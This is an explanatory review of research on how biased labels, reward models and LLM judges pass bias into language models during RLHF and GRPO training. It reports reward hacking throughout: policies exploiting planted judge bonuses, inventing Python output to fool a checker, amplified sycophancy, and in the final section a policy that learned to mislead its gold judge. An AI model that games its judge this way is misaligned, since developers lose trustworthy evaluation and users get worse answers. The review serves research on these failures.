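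For each case, Gaebler and colleagues prepared two answers, one recommending each job, and asked a model which answer better fitted Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. This gave 400 preference pairs. Whenever the preferred answer went against the stereotype, they then reversed the preference with probability q, which they varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Before any reversals, 52 to 58 per cent of the preferences matched the stereotype, depending on the model, and at q = 1 all of them did.

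At each dose they fitted two kinds of judge. The first kind was the ordinary neural reward model. They took five existing ones, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and trained each further on the corrupted pairs. The second kind computes the reward as a weighted sum of rubric scores:

reward = β₁ × score₁ + β₂ × score₂ + … + β₈₉ × score₈₉

The 89 criteria come from a list of 329 that Claude Opus 4.7 drew up from the constitution. They include overstated certainty and excessively harsh feedback. Fitting the judge means choosing the weights β that best reproduce the preferences.

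The way the rubric's discrimination criterion works explains much of the result. The grader removes the demographic cues from the prompt, gets a new answer from the model, and scores how much the original answer differs from it. The score measures the size of the difference but not its direction. A weight on this criterion can therefore reward or punish treating people differently, but it can't specifically reward recommending the typically female job to a woman. The rubric has no direct way to represent the pattern that the corrupted preferences share, however many of them are used to fit the weights. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that another criterion might happen to correlate with stereotyped answers and let in part of the bias.

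Each judge then chose the better of two prepared answers for the male and female versions of 1,000 new cases. Gaebler and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on the 2,000 chosen answers and some general instruction-following examples, then tested it on 200 further cases where it wrote its own answers. They did this with three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B.

As the dose of bias in the labels rose, models trained with neural judges made substantially more stereotyped recommendations, while the recommendations of those trained with rubric judges changed little. All three models showed this pattern. This is direct evidence that the bias the experimenters put into the labels passed into the trained models, which received only the choices of a judge trained on those labels, not the labels themselves.

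The bias also spread beyond jobs. Gaebler and colleagues asked the trained models which of two films to suggest to a friend, giving only the friend's name. In an archive of viewers' ratings, one film in each pair was a favourite of women and the other a favourite of men. Models trained with the more biased neural judges picked the film matching the friend's gender more often, although their task-specific training had covered only jobs and some of the names were new. They seem to have learned a general habit of using names to make guesses about people. The film test measures the spread of that habit better than it measures harm, because the task is to suggest a film the friend would probably enjoy, and a guess based on the ratings of people of the same gender may well be right.

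The two kinds of judge were fitted to somewhat different data. At this stage, the neural models trained on all 400 corrupted pairs and nothing else. Gaebler and colleagues fitted the rubric weights to 200 corrupted pairs together with about 600 uncorrupted rankings from other tasks, which diluted the bias. This dilution could explain some of the rubric's advantage but probably not all of it, because the rubric results barely changed even when every job preference followed the stereotype. A rerun with matched data would show how much the dilution contributed.

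### Finding a bias in the weights

Rubric judges offer a second kind of protection when the rubric does include the unwanted behaviour. Gaebler and colleagues tested this with sycophancy. They asked a model to rate a piece of writing from 1 to 5 after the user had said they either liked or disliked it. The average difference between the two ratings measures how far the model shifts its ratings toward the user's opinion.

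The labels were again a model's own rankings of prepared answers, made with the full constitution in view. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but when Gaebler and colleagues fitted the weights to Gemma's rankings, sycophancy received a positive weight, so the judge would have rewarded it. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Nobody had injected this bias. It was visible in the weighted sum as a single number with the wrong sign, and a neural reward model's parameters include no such number.

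They then subtracted a penalty of adjustable size:

new reward = old reward − penalty × (bending towards the user + bending away from the user)

The second term matters because a judge that penalized only agreement could train a model to contradict people for the sake of it. As the penalty rose, the gap between the two ratings shrank substantially in all three models. Training had used poems and mathematical solutions, but the gap also shrank on arguments. Some of the gap remained even at the largest penalty, partly because the grader sometimes gives the more sycophantic answer the lower sycophancy score. Scores on a broad knowledge test did not consistently decline.

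A developer could also rule out such errors in advance. In a second version of the judge, Gaebler and colleagues required every desirable behaviour to have a weight of zero or more and every undesirable one a weight of zero or less, exempting only the two criteria for political argument. The preference data could then determine how much honesty counts relative to clarity, but could not lead the judge to reward sycophancy. Results were similar to those with unconstrained weights. The constraint also made little difference in the gender experiment, which suggests that the choice of criteria did more to prevent the bias than the limits on their weights.

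### How far this evidence reaches

In Gaebler and colleagues' experiments, judges chose from a fixed set of prepared answers, and the model then learned to imitate the choices. This resembles a single round of best-of-N sampling followed by ordinary fine-tuning, rather than reinforcement learning in the usual sense. For the job task, N was 2, and the two answers were written to differ on exactly the point where the judge was biased. In GRPO, the policy writes the answers itself. If it rarely produces both recommendations for the same person, a biased judge has less to choose between. But the policy also gets many rounds to learn what the judge rewards, so a bias could grow well beyond its starting level, and the policy could learn to exploit weaknesses in a rubric judge that looked safe on prepared answers. Gaebler and colleagues leave both possibilities open. They also warn that a rubric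 does not control behaviour it leaves out, and that training may raise the score through that behaviour.

None of these studies followed a naturally occurring bias from an expert record through a judge and into a policy. Obermeyer and colleagues found a real bias in a real record, but the program they studied only predicted costs. Isley and colleagues used real expert scores with an artificial bias and tested only prediction. Gaebler and colleagues trained language models, but on an AI's preferences, with the gender bias added by hand. Goel is also an author of three of the four papers, including both that test rubrics on text, so an independent replication would be valuable. The critics' case is still plausible because each link has held where somebody tested it, and the mathematics of the first two doesn't depend on the field.

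### Whether a fairer label exists

Advocates of outcomes can reply that "label bias" requires a true quality to compare the label with, and that in much expert work nobody has access to one. Even Obermeyer and colleagues' measure of need, a count of diagnosed conditions, leaves out undiagnosed illness, which is probably more common among patients with poor access to care. Isley and colleagues concede that there is "no consensus on which factors admissions should reward", and give leadership experience as an example. On this view, citations and admission decisions are imperfect, but so is any standard that might replace them, and the recorded outcomes at least reflect the judgement of many people.

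They can add that with a rubric, the bias comes from whoever writes the criteria instead of from the record. The admissions rubric contains what one programme's staff thought important. The criteria in *From Constitutions to Control* were derived from one company's document by that company's model. Another experiment by Gaebler and colleagues shows how much power the choice of criteria gives. They raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount, and all three models' answers to political questions moved to the right, including on topics absent from training. At the extreme settings, Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of the range that existing models cover. The paper accepts that neither constitutions nor preference data settle whose values a model should reflect.

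A rubric that removes experts' bias may also lose some of their expertise. Gong and colleagues hold that experts can't fully state the standards they apply. If so, any list of criteria will be incomplete. Isley and colleagues' results give this some support. When they fitted their model to a random tenth of its features, gender bias stayed near zero, but the chosen class was weaker than with the full set. They also note that in some medical settings a patient's group predicts risk, so a rubric that excludes it can make predictions worse for those patients.

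The critics' best answer is that people can argue about a rubric. An applicant or a dean can ask why a calculus grade counts for so much, but nobody can challenge a thousand unlabelled numbers in this way. This helps less when the weights come from a biased record, as they did in the test with favoured majors, because a large weight on economics degrees may look sensible to readers. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting better labels for a small subset, too few to train on but enough to show which features improve predictions of the outcome that matters. For research papers, this could mean asking specialists to assess a few hundred of them with authors and citation counts hidden. Each paper would need several reviewers, because individual reviewers agree so little.

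## The case that optimisation strengthens whatever the judge favours

Gaebler and colleagues followed a bias from the labels, through the judge, into the trained model. Other researchers put more of the blame on optimisation. They argue that reinforcement learning makes whatever scores well more common, so a slight preference in the judge can come to appear in nearly all of the policy's outputs. Their argument applies wherever the preference came from, whether the judge was trained on citations or is an LLM given only a prompt.

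### How a bonus changes the policy

For a single prompt, the problem of maximising the average reward under a KL penalty of weight β has an exact solution. Write π₀(y) for the probability of answer y under the starting policy, π(y) for its probability under the best possible policy, and r(y) for the judge's score. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective. This requires r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) to have the same value for every answer, and rearranging gives

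π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a weight that rises exponentially with its score.

Now suppose the judge adds a bonus b to answers with some feature, such as a confident tone, and that answers with and without the feature otherwise score alike. Then

odds of the feature after training = odds before training × exp(b/β)

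If 20 per cent of answers sound confident before training, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. With b = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the multiplier is e², about 7.4, which raises the odds to 1.85 and the share of confident answers to about 65 per cent. The table shows the share after training for other starting shares and values of β, with the same bonus.

| Share before training (%) | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
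|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 13 |
| 20 | 29 | 65 | 97 |
| 50 | 62 | 88 | 99 |
| 99 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.99 |

A feature that is almost always present can hardly become more common, and one that never occurs stays at zero because multiplying a rate of zero gives zero. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reach the same result for GRPO: a kind of answer whose starting rate is exactly 0 or 1 stays at that rate. The judge can also reward a rare feature only when it appears. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, fewer than one per cent of groups of eight answers contain it. But a run that scores a million answers will contain about a thousand examples, so rarity may only delay the growth.

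### When a feature becomes more common

Real answers with and without a feature differ in other ways too. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a result that allows for this. Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so the formulas below are converted. For any feature, coded 1 if an answer has it and 0 if not,

change in frequency = Cov(feature, exp(reward/β)) / Z

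with the covariance taken over the starting policy's answers. If p is the feature's starting frequency, and M₁ and M₀ are the averages of exp(reward/β) among answers with and without it, this becomes

change in frequency = p(1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the starting policy is evenly divided and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. For example, a model that stays sure of a fact whatever the user believes rarely writes sycophantic answers, so optimisation has little sycophancy to amplify.

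When β is large, so that optimisation is weak, the formula simplifies:

change in frequency ≈ p(1 − p) × (reward tilt) / β

A feature's reward tilt is the average reward of answers with the feature minus the average reward of answers without it, on the same prompt. Under weak optimisation, a feature becomes more common if its tilt is positive and less common if negative.

The tilt reflects everything that affects the score, including quality. Suppose a user holds a false belief, and the judge gives one point for correcting it and half a point for agreeing with the user. The tilt towards agreement is −0.5, and with β = 0.25 an initial agreement rate of 20 per cent falls to 3 per cent. An unbiased judge would have reduced it to 0.5 per cent. A judge biased towards a behaviour can therefore still make it rarer, though less so than an unbiased judge would. An unbiased judge can also make a feature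 more common if it tends to accompany better answers. In *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026), a model's better answers tended to contain the word "AI", and selection by independent reward models with no preference for the word made it more common in the model's answers.

Strong optimisation can reverse the direction, because the exponential gives great weight to the highest scores. In a hypothetical case, every correcting answer scores 1, and agreeing answers score 0 except for one in a hundred that scores 3. The tilt is negative, and with β = 1 agreement falls from 20 to 10 per cent. With β = 0.25, the few high-scoring agreeing answers receive most of the weight, and agreement rises to 88 per cent. A developer who checked only average scores, or only the early part of training, would expect agreement to fall.

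Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule, which holds exactly as long as no two answers tie:

change in frequency = N × Cov(feature, U^(N − 1))

where U is the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than the one in question. Only the ranking matters here. If the answers are so close in quality that even a tiny bonus decides between them, the selected answer will have the feature unless none of the N answers has it. A feature with a starting frequency of 20 per cent then appears in 59 per cent of selected answers when N is 4 and in 97 per cent when N is 16.

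### GRPO and small differences in score

The tilt formula leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a step that can give a small gap in score the same effect as a large one. Suppose the policy writes eight equally good answers, and three of them have a feature for which the judge adds 0.02 to the score. The average bonus is 0.0075 and the population standard deviation is 0.0097, so the three answers get an advantage of +1.29 and the other five get −0.77. If the feature were worth 0.2, the advantages would be the same.

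When answers differ only in whether they have the feature, the advantages of those with it and those without it differ by at least 2, whatever the size of the bonus. As a rough guide, a reward difference of 2 in the tilt formula, with β = 0.25, multiplies the odds by about 3,000. Real groups are less extreme because their answers also differ in quality. If the quality scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, a bonus of 0.02 changes an answer's advantage by only about 0.04. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) explains that dividing by the standard deviation keeps the sign of every advantage but weights each group by the inverse of its spread. A small bias therefore has the most influence on prompts where the answers are nearly tied.

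In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents in a simulated environment, where they earned 10 points for completing a task and a small bonus based on how well they predicted their next observation. When every attempt in a group failed, the bonus was one of the few things that could still distinguish the attempts, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarged its effect. Wang tried bonus coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. Advantages reached about 7 to 9 in all three runs, with no trend across coefficients, and the success rate ended at 1 per cent or less in each. The agents had learned to stay where everything was predictable. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of training without the bonus. A fixed rule scored the predictions, but the arithmetic would be the same for a judge's bias.

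Developers can use a version of GRPO without the division, such as Dr. GRPO. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the treatment of the standard deviation as the main difference between GRPO and two popular variants, including Dr. GRPO. Without the division, the advantages in the example above would be +0.0125 and −0.0075 for a bonus of 0.02, and ten times larger for a bonus of 0.2. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this change with a Bradley-Terry reward model. Removing the division raised the trained policy's win rate from 57.0 to 61.2 per cent on a general benchmark and from 61.1 to 68.1 per cent on creative writing. It made little difference on mathematics with exact right-or-wrong rewards. The paper's explanation is that tiny differences between a reward model's scores are mostly noise, which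 the division magnifies. A language model decided the wins on the general benchmark, so the result doesn't show whether the policy became less biased.

Dividing by each group's standard deviation is not always harmful. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studies recommendation systems whose reward is the share of people who named an item. It proves that, in what it describes as a worst case, a single vote out of 40 can receive the same advantage as a unanimous choice. One model's training broke down under this reward. Another model, trained with a control on length, learned normally, and the division helped it.

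### From labellers' choices to reward tilt

For a reward model fitted to pairs of answers, Shapira and colleagues also show how bias in the labels becomes tilt. Reversing the Bradley-Terry formula gives

r(A) − r(B) = log(P / (1 − P))

where P is the probability that a labeller prefers A. If labellers choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 60 per cent of the time, a reward model that fits them perfectly scores agreement 0.41 higher. With β = 0.25, that raises an agreement rate of 20 per cent to 56 per cent. The same calculation applies to expert outcomes. If papers using a fashionable method win 60 per cent of citation comparisons against equally good papers, a reward model fitted to those comparisons will favour the method by 0.41.

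When there are many answers, the tilt is the average of this logarithm over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. Its sign can differ from the majority preference. Suppose labellers compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections. They prefer the agreeing answer to each of nine corrections 55 per cent of the time, but to the tenth, an excellent one, only 5 per cent of the time. Although the agreeing answer is favoured in nine of the ten pairs, the average is −0.11, so the reward model learns to favour correction overall.

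These results assume unlimited data and a reward model that can represent the labellers' preferences exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for reward models that can't. For example, if all choice probabilities lie between 10 and 90 per cent and the fitted model's estimates are off by two percentage points on average, the tilt can be at most 0.22 below the labellers' average. A consistent 60 per cent preference for agreement would therefore still produce a positive tilt.

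Labellers might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that shared misconceptions make sycophancy worse when people label the answers to their own questions, since a person with a mistaken belief then also decides which answer is better.

### Tilt in existing judges and its effects

Shapira and colleagues tested how common positive tilt is. They took factual questions and added either a false belief held by the user or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The correcting answers scored higher on average for most prompts, but the agreeing answers scored higher for roughly 30 to 40 per cent. Because they instructed the model to agree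 or correct, these answers may differ from the ones a policy would write without such instructions, which are the ones the theorem covers.

To check whether tilt predicts behaviour, they measured it on answers from a different model, divided the prompts into a positive and a negative group, and applied best-of-N sampling to each. As N grew, agreement with the user's error became more common in the positive group and less common in the negative group, as predicted. They also compared a model before and after training with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, and found more sycophancy afterwards across the full set of prompts, but that comparison doesn't show which prompts caused the increase. A minority with positive tilt could be responsible if their tilts are large or if the starting model's answers to them were the most evenly split between agreeing and disagreeing with the user. Shapira and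 colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement that would keep its rate at the starting level, but they did not train a policy with it.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether training a policy amplifies its judge's biases. An LLM judge scored answers against a rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature. The features were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a particular format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on each bias, in both instruction following and medical advice.

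In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting between step 68 and step 478. It did not learn to exploit blessing phrases in instruction following or the special format in medicine. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare for the policy to discover in the time available, which would fit the p(1 − p) factor. Policies usually discovered a bias sooner if the feature already tended to accompany good answers. In medicine, exploitation began at step 68 for blessing phrases, which were about as common in successful answers as in others, and at step 460 for self-praise, which was more common in unsuccessful answers.

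The exploitation also reduced the policies' skill. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the starting model's score on a medical benchmark from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

Wang and colleagues repeated some runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. With a larger bonus, the model discovered the feature earlier, but the bonus hardly affected how quickly the feature spread afterwards. In one setting, the feature's share among high-scoring answers took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 per cent regardless of the bonus. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of producing the required format. GRPO may also contribute, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels much of the difference between a small bonus and a large one.

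### Random errors and repeated errors

Over many scores, a judge's random errors largely average out, but a bias does not, even if it is much smaller. Suppose a judge scores groups of eight equally good answers. Each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the three answers in each group that have a certain feature also get a bonus of 0.02. In one group, random error typically makes the average score of those three answers differ from that of the other five by about 0.15, seven times the bonus. Averaged over 1,000 groups, the random difference shrinks to about 0.005, while the bonus is still 0.02.

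Experiments confirm that policies can tolerate a lot of random error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on Python problems with unit tests as the judge, and reversed all the test results for a group with probability q. A reversal changes the sign of every advantage, so the expected advantage is 1 − 2q times the correct one. At q = 0.2, it keeps its sign and 60 per cent of its size. With correct rewards, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 89.0 per cent. It finished within one point of that score when q was 0.2 or less, and within about two points when q was 0.3, though the uncertainty allows for somewhat larger losses. Reversing the results of individual answers or tests at a rate of 10 per cent did more damage, lowering the peak score by roughly three to five points in one or two runs of each kind.

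Rad and colleagues explain this tolerance with a single number:

J = P(judge accepts a good answer) − P(judge accepts a bad answer)

If J is positive, good answers become more common, and random error mainly slows this down. If J is zero, the policy drifts, and if J is negative, bad answers take over. In the paper's Python experiments, learning changed direction at J = 0, as predicted.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found that with a fixed training budget or a KL penalty, random errors also lower the final result, by an amount that varies greatly between models. In one study they cite, reversing the rewards on 40 per cent of questions reduced a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test only from 75.9 to 72.0 per cent, while reversing 30 per cent caused a Llama model to collapse. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained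 a policy used a Qwen model and most of the tasks were mathematical.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that no level of noise is safe, with measurable losses at 20 to 30 per cent. Gupta and Joshi attribute the disagreement to the kind of error. The incorrect labels in that study were the model's own wrong answers, so training repeatedly rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make. The average loss across five mathematics benchmarks ranged from 1.5 points with 10 per cent of labels wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

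Even a random reward may not be neutral. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards improved a Qwen mathematics model by 21.4 points on a standard test, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that GRPO's limit on update size strengthened the Qwen model's existing habit of reasoning in a style resembling computer code. Another is that the model had already seen the test questions. Researchers haven't settled on an explanation, but good results under a noisy judge are weak evidence that the policy learned from the judge.

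In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison of random and systematic error. They trained models on sums with decimals, using a checker that was exact apart from errors they had added. Moderate random errors delayed learning but barely changed the final accuracy. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing the word "python", Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent for the exact checker. The model had learned to write something resembling a Python program and make up its output. Accepting any answer containing "Certainly" did less harm, leaving accuracy at 64.3 per cent, because the model could add the word and still do the sum correctly.

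Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. The outcome depended largely on how often a phrase appeared before training and whether the answers containing it tended to be correct. Common phrases led to collapse if they were associated with wrong answers and to a plateau if they were associated with right ones. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers became rarer and did no harm, because the reward for correct answers discouraged them.

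In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, above or below, and accuracy levelled off too early. Egashira and colleagues then had the checker accept wrong answers on one side only. It made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the models did worse, especially the OLMo model, probably because the remaining errors all pushed them in the same direction.

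## The case that a more accurate judge is enough

Wang, Hao and colleagues planted the biases that their policies learned to exploit, and a developer could reply that a good judge wouldn't have such biases. On this view, policies pick up bias because their judges are weak, so the problem should shrink as developers use larger judges, let them reason before scoring, or pool several judges' votes. The algebra supports this view in the limiting case where a judge gives no bonus for a feature, because training then doesn't make that feature more common among otherwise equal answers.

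The argument that a more accurate judge is enough works only if the judge is accurate about quality. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed that a model can get better at predicting a biased label while getting worse at measuring quality, so a model that predicts citations more accurately may still favour famous laboratories. Most tests of the argument leave out expert records and measure accuracy against an answer key, a rubric or a stronger model.

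### Larger judges

In Gao and colleagues' early experiments, policies over-optimised less against larger reward models. Gupta and Joshi report a similar contrast from Plesner and colleagues' work, in which the best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school mathematics problems and had a language model decide, without the answer key, whether each solution was correct, then used the key to count how many wrong solutions the judge accepted. At its threshold, each judge initially accepted 80 per cent of correct solutions. The table gives results for a policy with half a billion parameters and three judges from one model family, Qwen2.5. The second column is the AUC, here the chance that the judge scores a correct solution above a wrong one.

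| Judge's parameters | AUC (%) | Wrong solutions accepted at the start (%) | Wrong solutions accepted late in training (%) | Policy's final accuracy (%), from 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74 | 45 | 99 | 9 |
| 3 billion | 84 | 27 | 86 | 25 |
| 7 billion | 89 | 16 | 47 | 33 |

Across the twelve policy-judge pairings, judges with a higher AUC tended to be harder to fool (rank correlation −0.69). But no pairing raised accuracy on new problems by more than four points at any stage of training. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points when Wang used the answer key as the reward. Training with the largest judge therefore did little harm, but Wang could not detect that the policies learned anything from it.

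Across model families, a judge's size was also a poor predictor of how many more wrong solutions it would accept. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the increase was 37 per cent of the largest possible for the Qwen judge, 67 per cent for a Llama judge and 85 per cent for an OLMo judge. The wrong solutions they accepted mostly contained ordinary mistakes in fluent prose. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted one whose only error was in the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. All of Wang's judges answered yes or no without reasoning first, and a judge that worked through the sum might have caught the error.

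### A weak and a strong judge in medicine and science

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, ran a more detailed test in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies with GRPO on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, they trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping the other training settings identical. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, scored the policies' answers on the same rubrics.

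A policy's reward can rise because its answers improve or because they trigger more of the judge's mistakes. To tell these apart, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judge's decisions every 25 steps and picked out the criteria that it credited now but had not credited at the previous check. They define the exploitation rate as the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

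Suppose a reply newly earns credit for criteria worth 8, 7 and 5 points, and all three panel members reject the 5-point award. The exploitation rate is then 5/20, or 25 per cent. The measure is conservative because an award doesn't count as exploitation if even one panel member accepts it.

| Field | Judge | Agreement with panel before training (%) | Exploitation rate during training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
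| Medicine | Weak | 82.9 | rose from 39 to 65 |
| Science | Weak | 75.8 | rose from 63 to 75 |
| Medicine | Strong | 92.1 | 15 to 21, no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 92.1 | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

By the end of training, the policies trained with the weak judge were mostly learning to earn credit they did not deserve. The panel's average score for the medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36, while the weak judge's scores kept rising. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge also improved at first, from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and remained at 0.316 at step 450.

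The weak judge would have looked much safer in a test on a fixed set of answers. On the starting model's medical answers, the panel found by majority vote that the weak judge had wrongly credited 10.3 per cent of all criteria. At the first check in training, however, the panel unanimously rejected 39 per cent of the weak judge's new credits. The two percentages have different denominators, but the new credits show what the policy is learning. The two judges also scored close together when tested against about 3,200 pass-or-fail decisions by medical experts. The weak judge scored 76.3 and the strong one 80.2 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally. The panel's members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, so by this test they were hardly better than the strong judge they were checking.

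Larger policies didn't solve the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge, using policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave these policies higher scores, but their exploitation rates also began near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

### How the judges were fooled

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 undeserved credits from the four main runs and had language models sort them by cause. The errors fell into three groups of similar size:

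- Partial satisfaction (36.0 per cent): the criterion has several parts, and the judge gives full credit for some of them. If a criterion asks for a drug's dose and its side effects, for example, the judge might accept the dose alone.
- Reading between the lines (34.6 per cent): the judge credits a statement that the answer only implies, or accepts a recommendation without the explanation that the criterion demands.
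- Loose matching (29.4 per cent): the judge accepts a related idea, or any discussion of the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three kinds of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. All three kinds favour answers that touch on many relevant points without being exact about any of them, so they are unlikely to cancel out as random errors would.

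Measuring exploitation requires three expensive models to check every criterion, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a cheaper warning sign, the self-internalisation gap. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt and have the policy write ten answers to each question. They then calculate how likely the policy would be to write the same answers without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

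The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to answer as if it had seen the rubric. Answers written with the rubric in view make a good target. On medical questions, the panel gave even the starting model 0.75 when that model could see the rubric, about twice the best score that the policy trained with the weak judge reached without it.

In all four main runs, the gap correlated strongly with the panel's scores (0.91 to 0.97). Under the weak judge, the gap stopped improving partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. A developer looking only at the training judge's scores would have had no reason to stop there. The gap could therefore be used to choose a stopping point without a panel. But because its target is an answer that follows the rubric, it can't be used to find faults in the rubric itself.

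### What the rubric leaves out

This kind of fault appeared in the medical run with the strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the trained policy with its starting model on 500 questions. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of the questions when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 per cent when it judged without the rubric.

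| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues propose that the cause is what the rubrics reward. About 90 per cent of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a clear style, and less than 9 per cent was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts that an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way in which it might mislead. Over training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. By weight, the share of the criteria for including things that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, but its score on the criteria for avoiding things fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Longer answers contained more claims,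 and more of those claims were false. Gaebler and colleagues had warned that training can raise a rubric score through behaviour that the rubric omits, which apparently happened here.

A better judge still reduced the damage. In separate ratings of all four runs, the overall score in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

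The size of the reversal is uncertain. When judging without the rubric, the panel had instructions to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This rule is sensible for medical advice, but it probably explains part of the preference for the starting model. On HealthBench questions, the same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, did not retrain with a rebalanced rubric to test their explanation, and had no human experts compare the trained policy's answers with the starting model's.

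### Judges that reason

A judge that reasons before it scores might catch errors that a judge scoring immediately would miss. Liu and colleagues tested this using GPT-OSS-120B as a gold judge, whose scores they defined as correct. They trained smaller judges on about 164,000 of its scores, then used those judges to train policies. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately. Others were first trained to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then trained with a reward for matching its scores.

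Several types of judge agreed with the gold judge almost equally well on a fixed test set, but they produced very different policies. Agreement is measured as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Small judge | Agreement | Gold judge's score for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.82 | low by the end |
| The same, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.72 | low by the end |
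| 8 billion, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 85.99 | low by the end |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.94 | kept rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.34 | kept rising |

Every policy eventually earned nearly full marks from the judge that trained it. A larger judge without reasoning delayed the fall in the gold judge's scores and raised their peak, but did not prevent the fall. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it either. The rubrics raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement above that of both successful judges, yet the policy it trained still failed. A developer who chose the judge with the highest agreement score would have chosen a bad one for training.

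The judges with copied reasoning produced policies that scored highly with the gold judge, but when Liu and colleagues read the answers of one such policy, they found that it had learned to mislead the gold judge instead of serving the user. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions to guard against this, without success. The policy's method also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark. Although the policy had only 8 billion parameters, it won about 90 per cent of its creative-writing comparisons against the benchmark's baseline model and ranked above several much stronger models.

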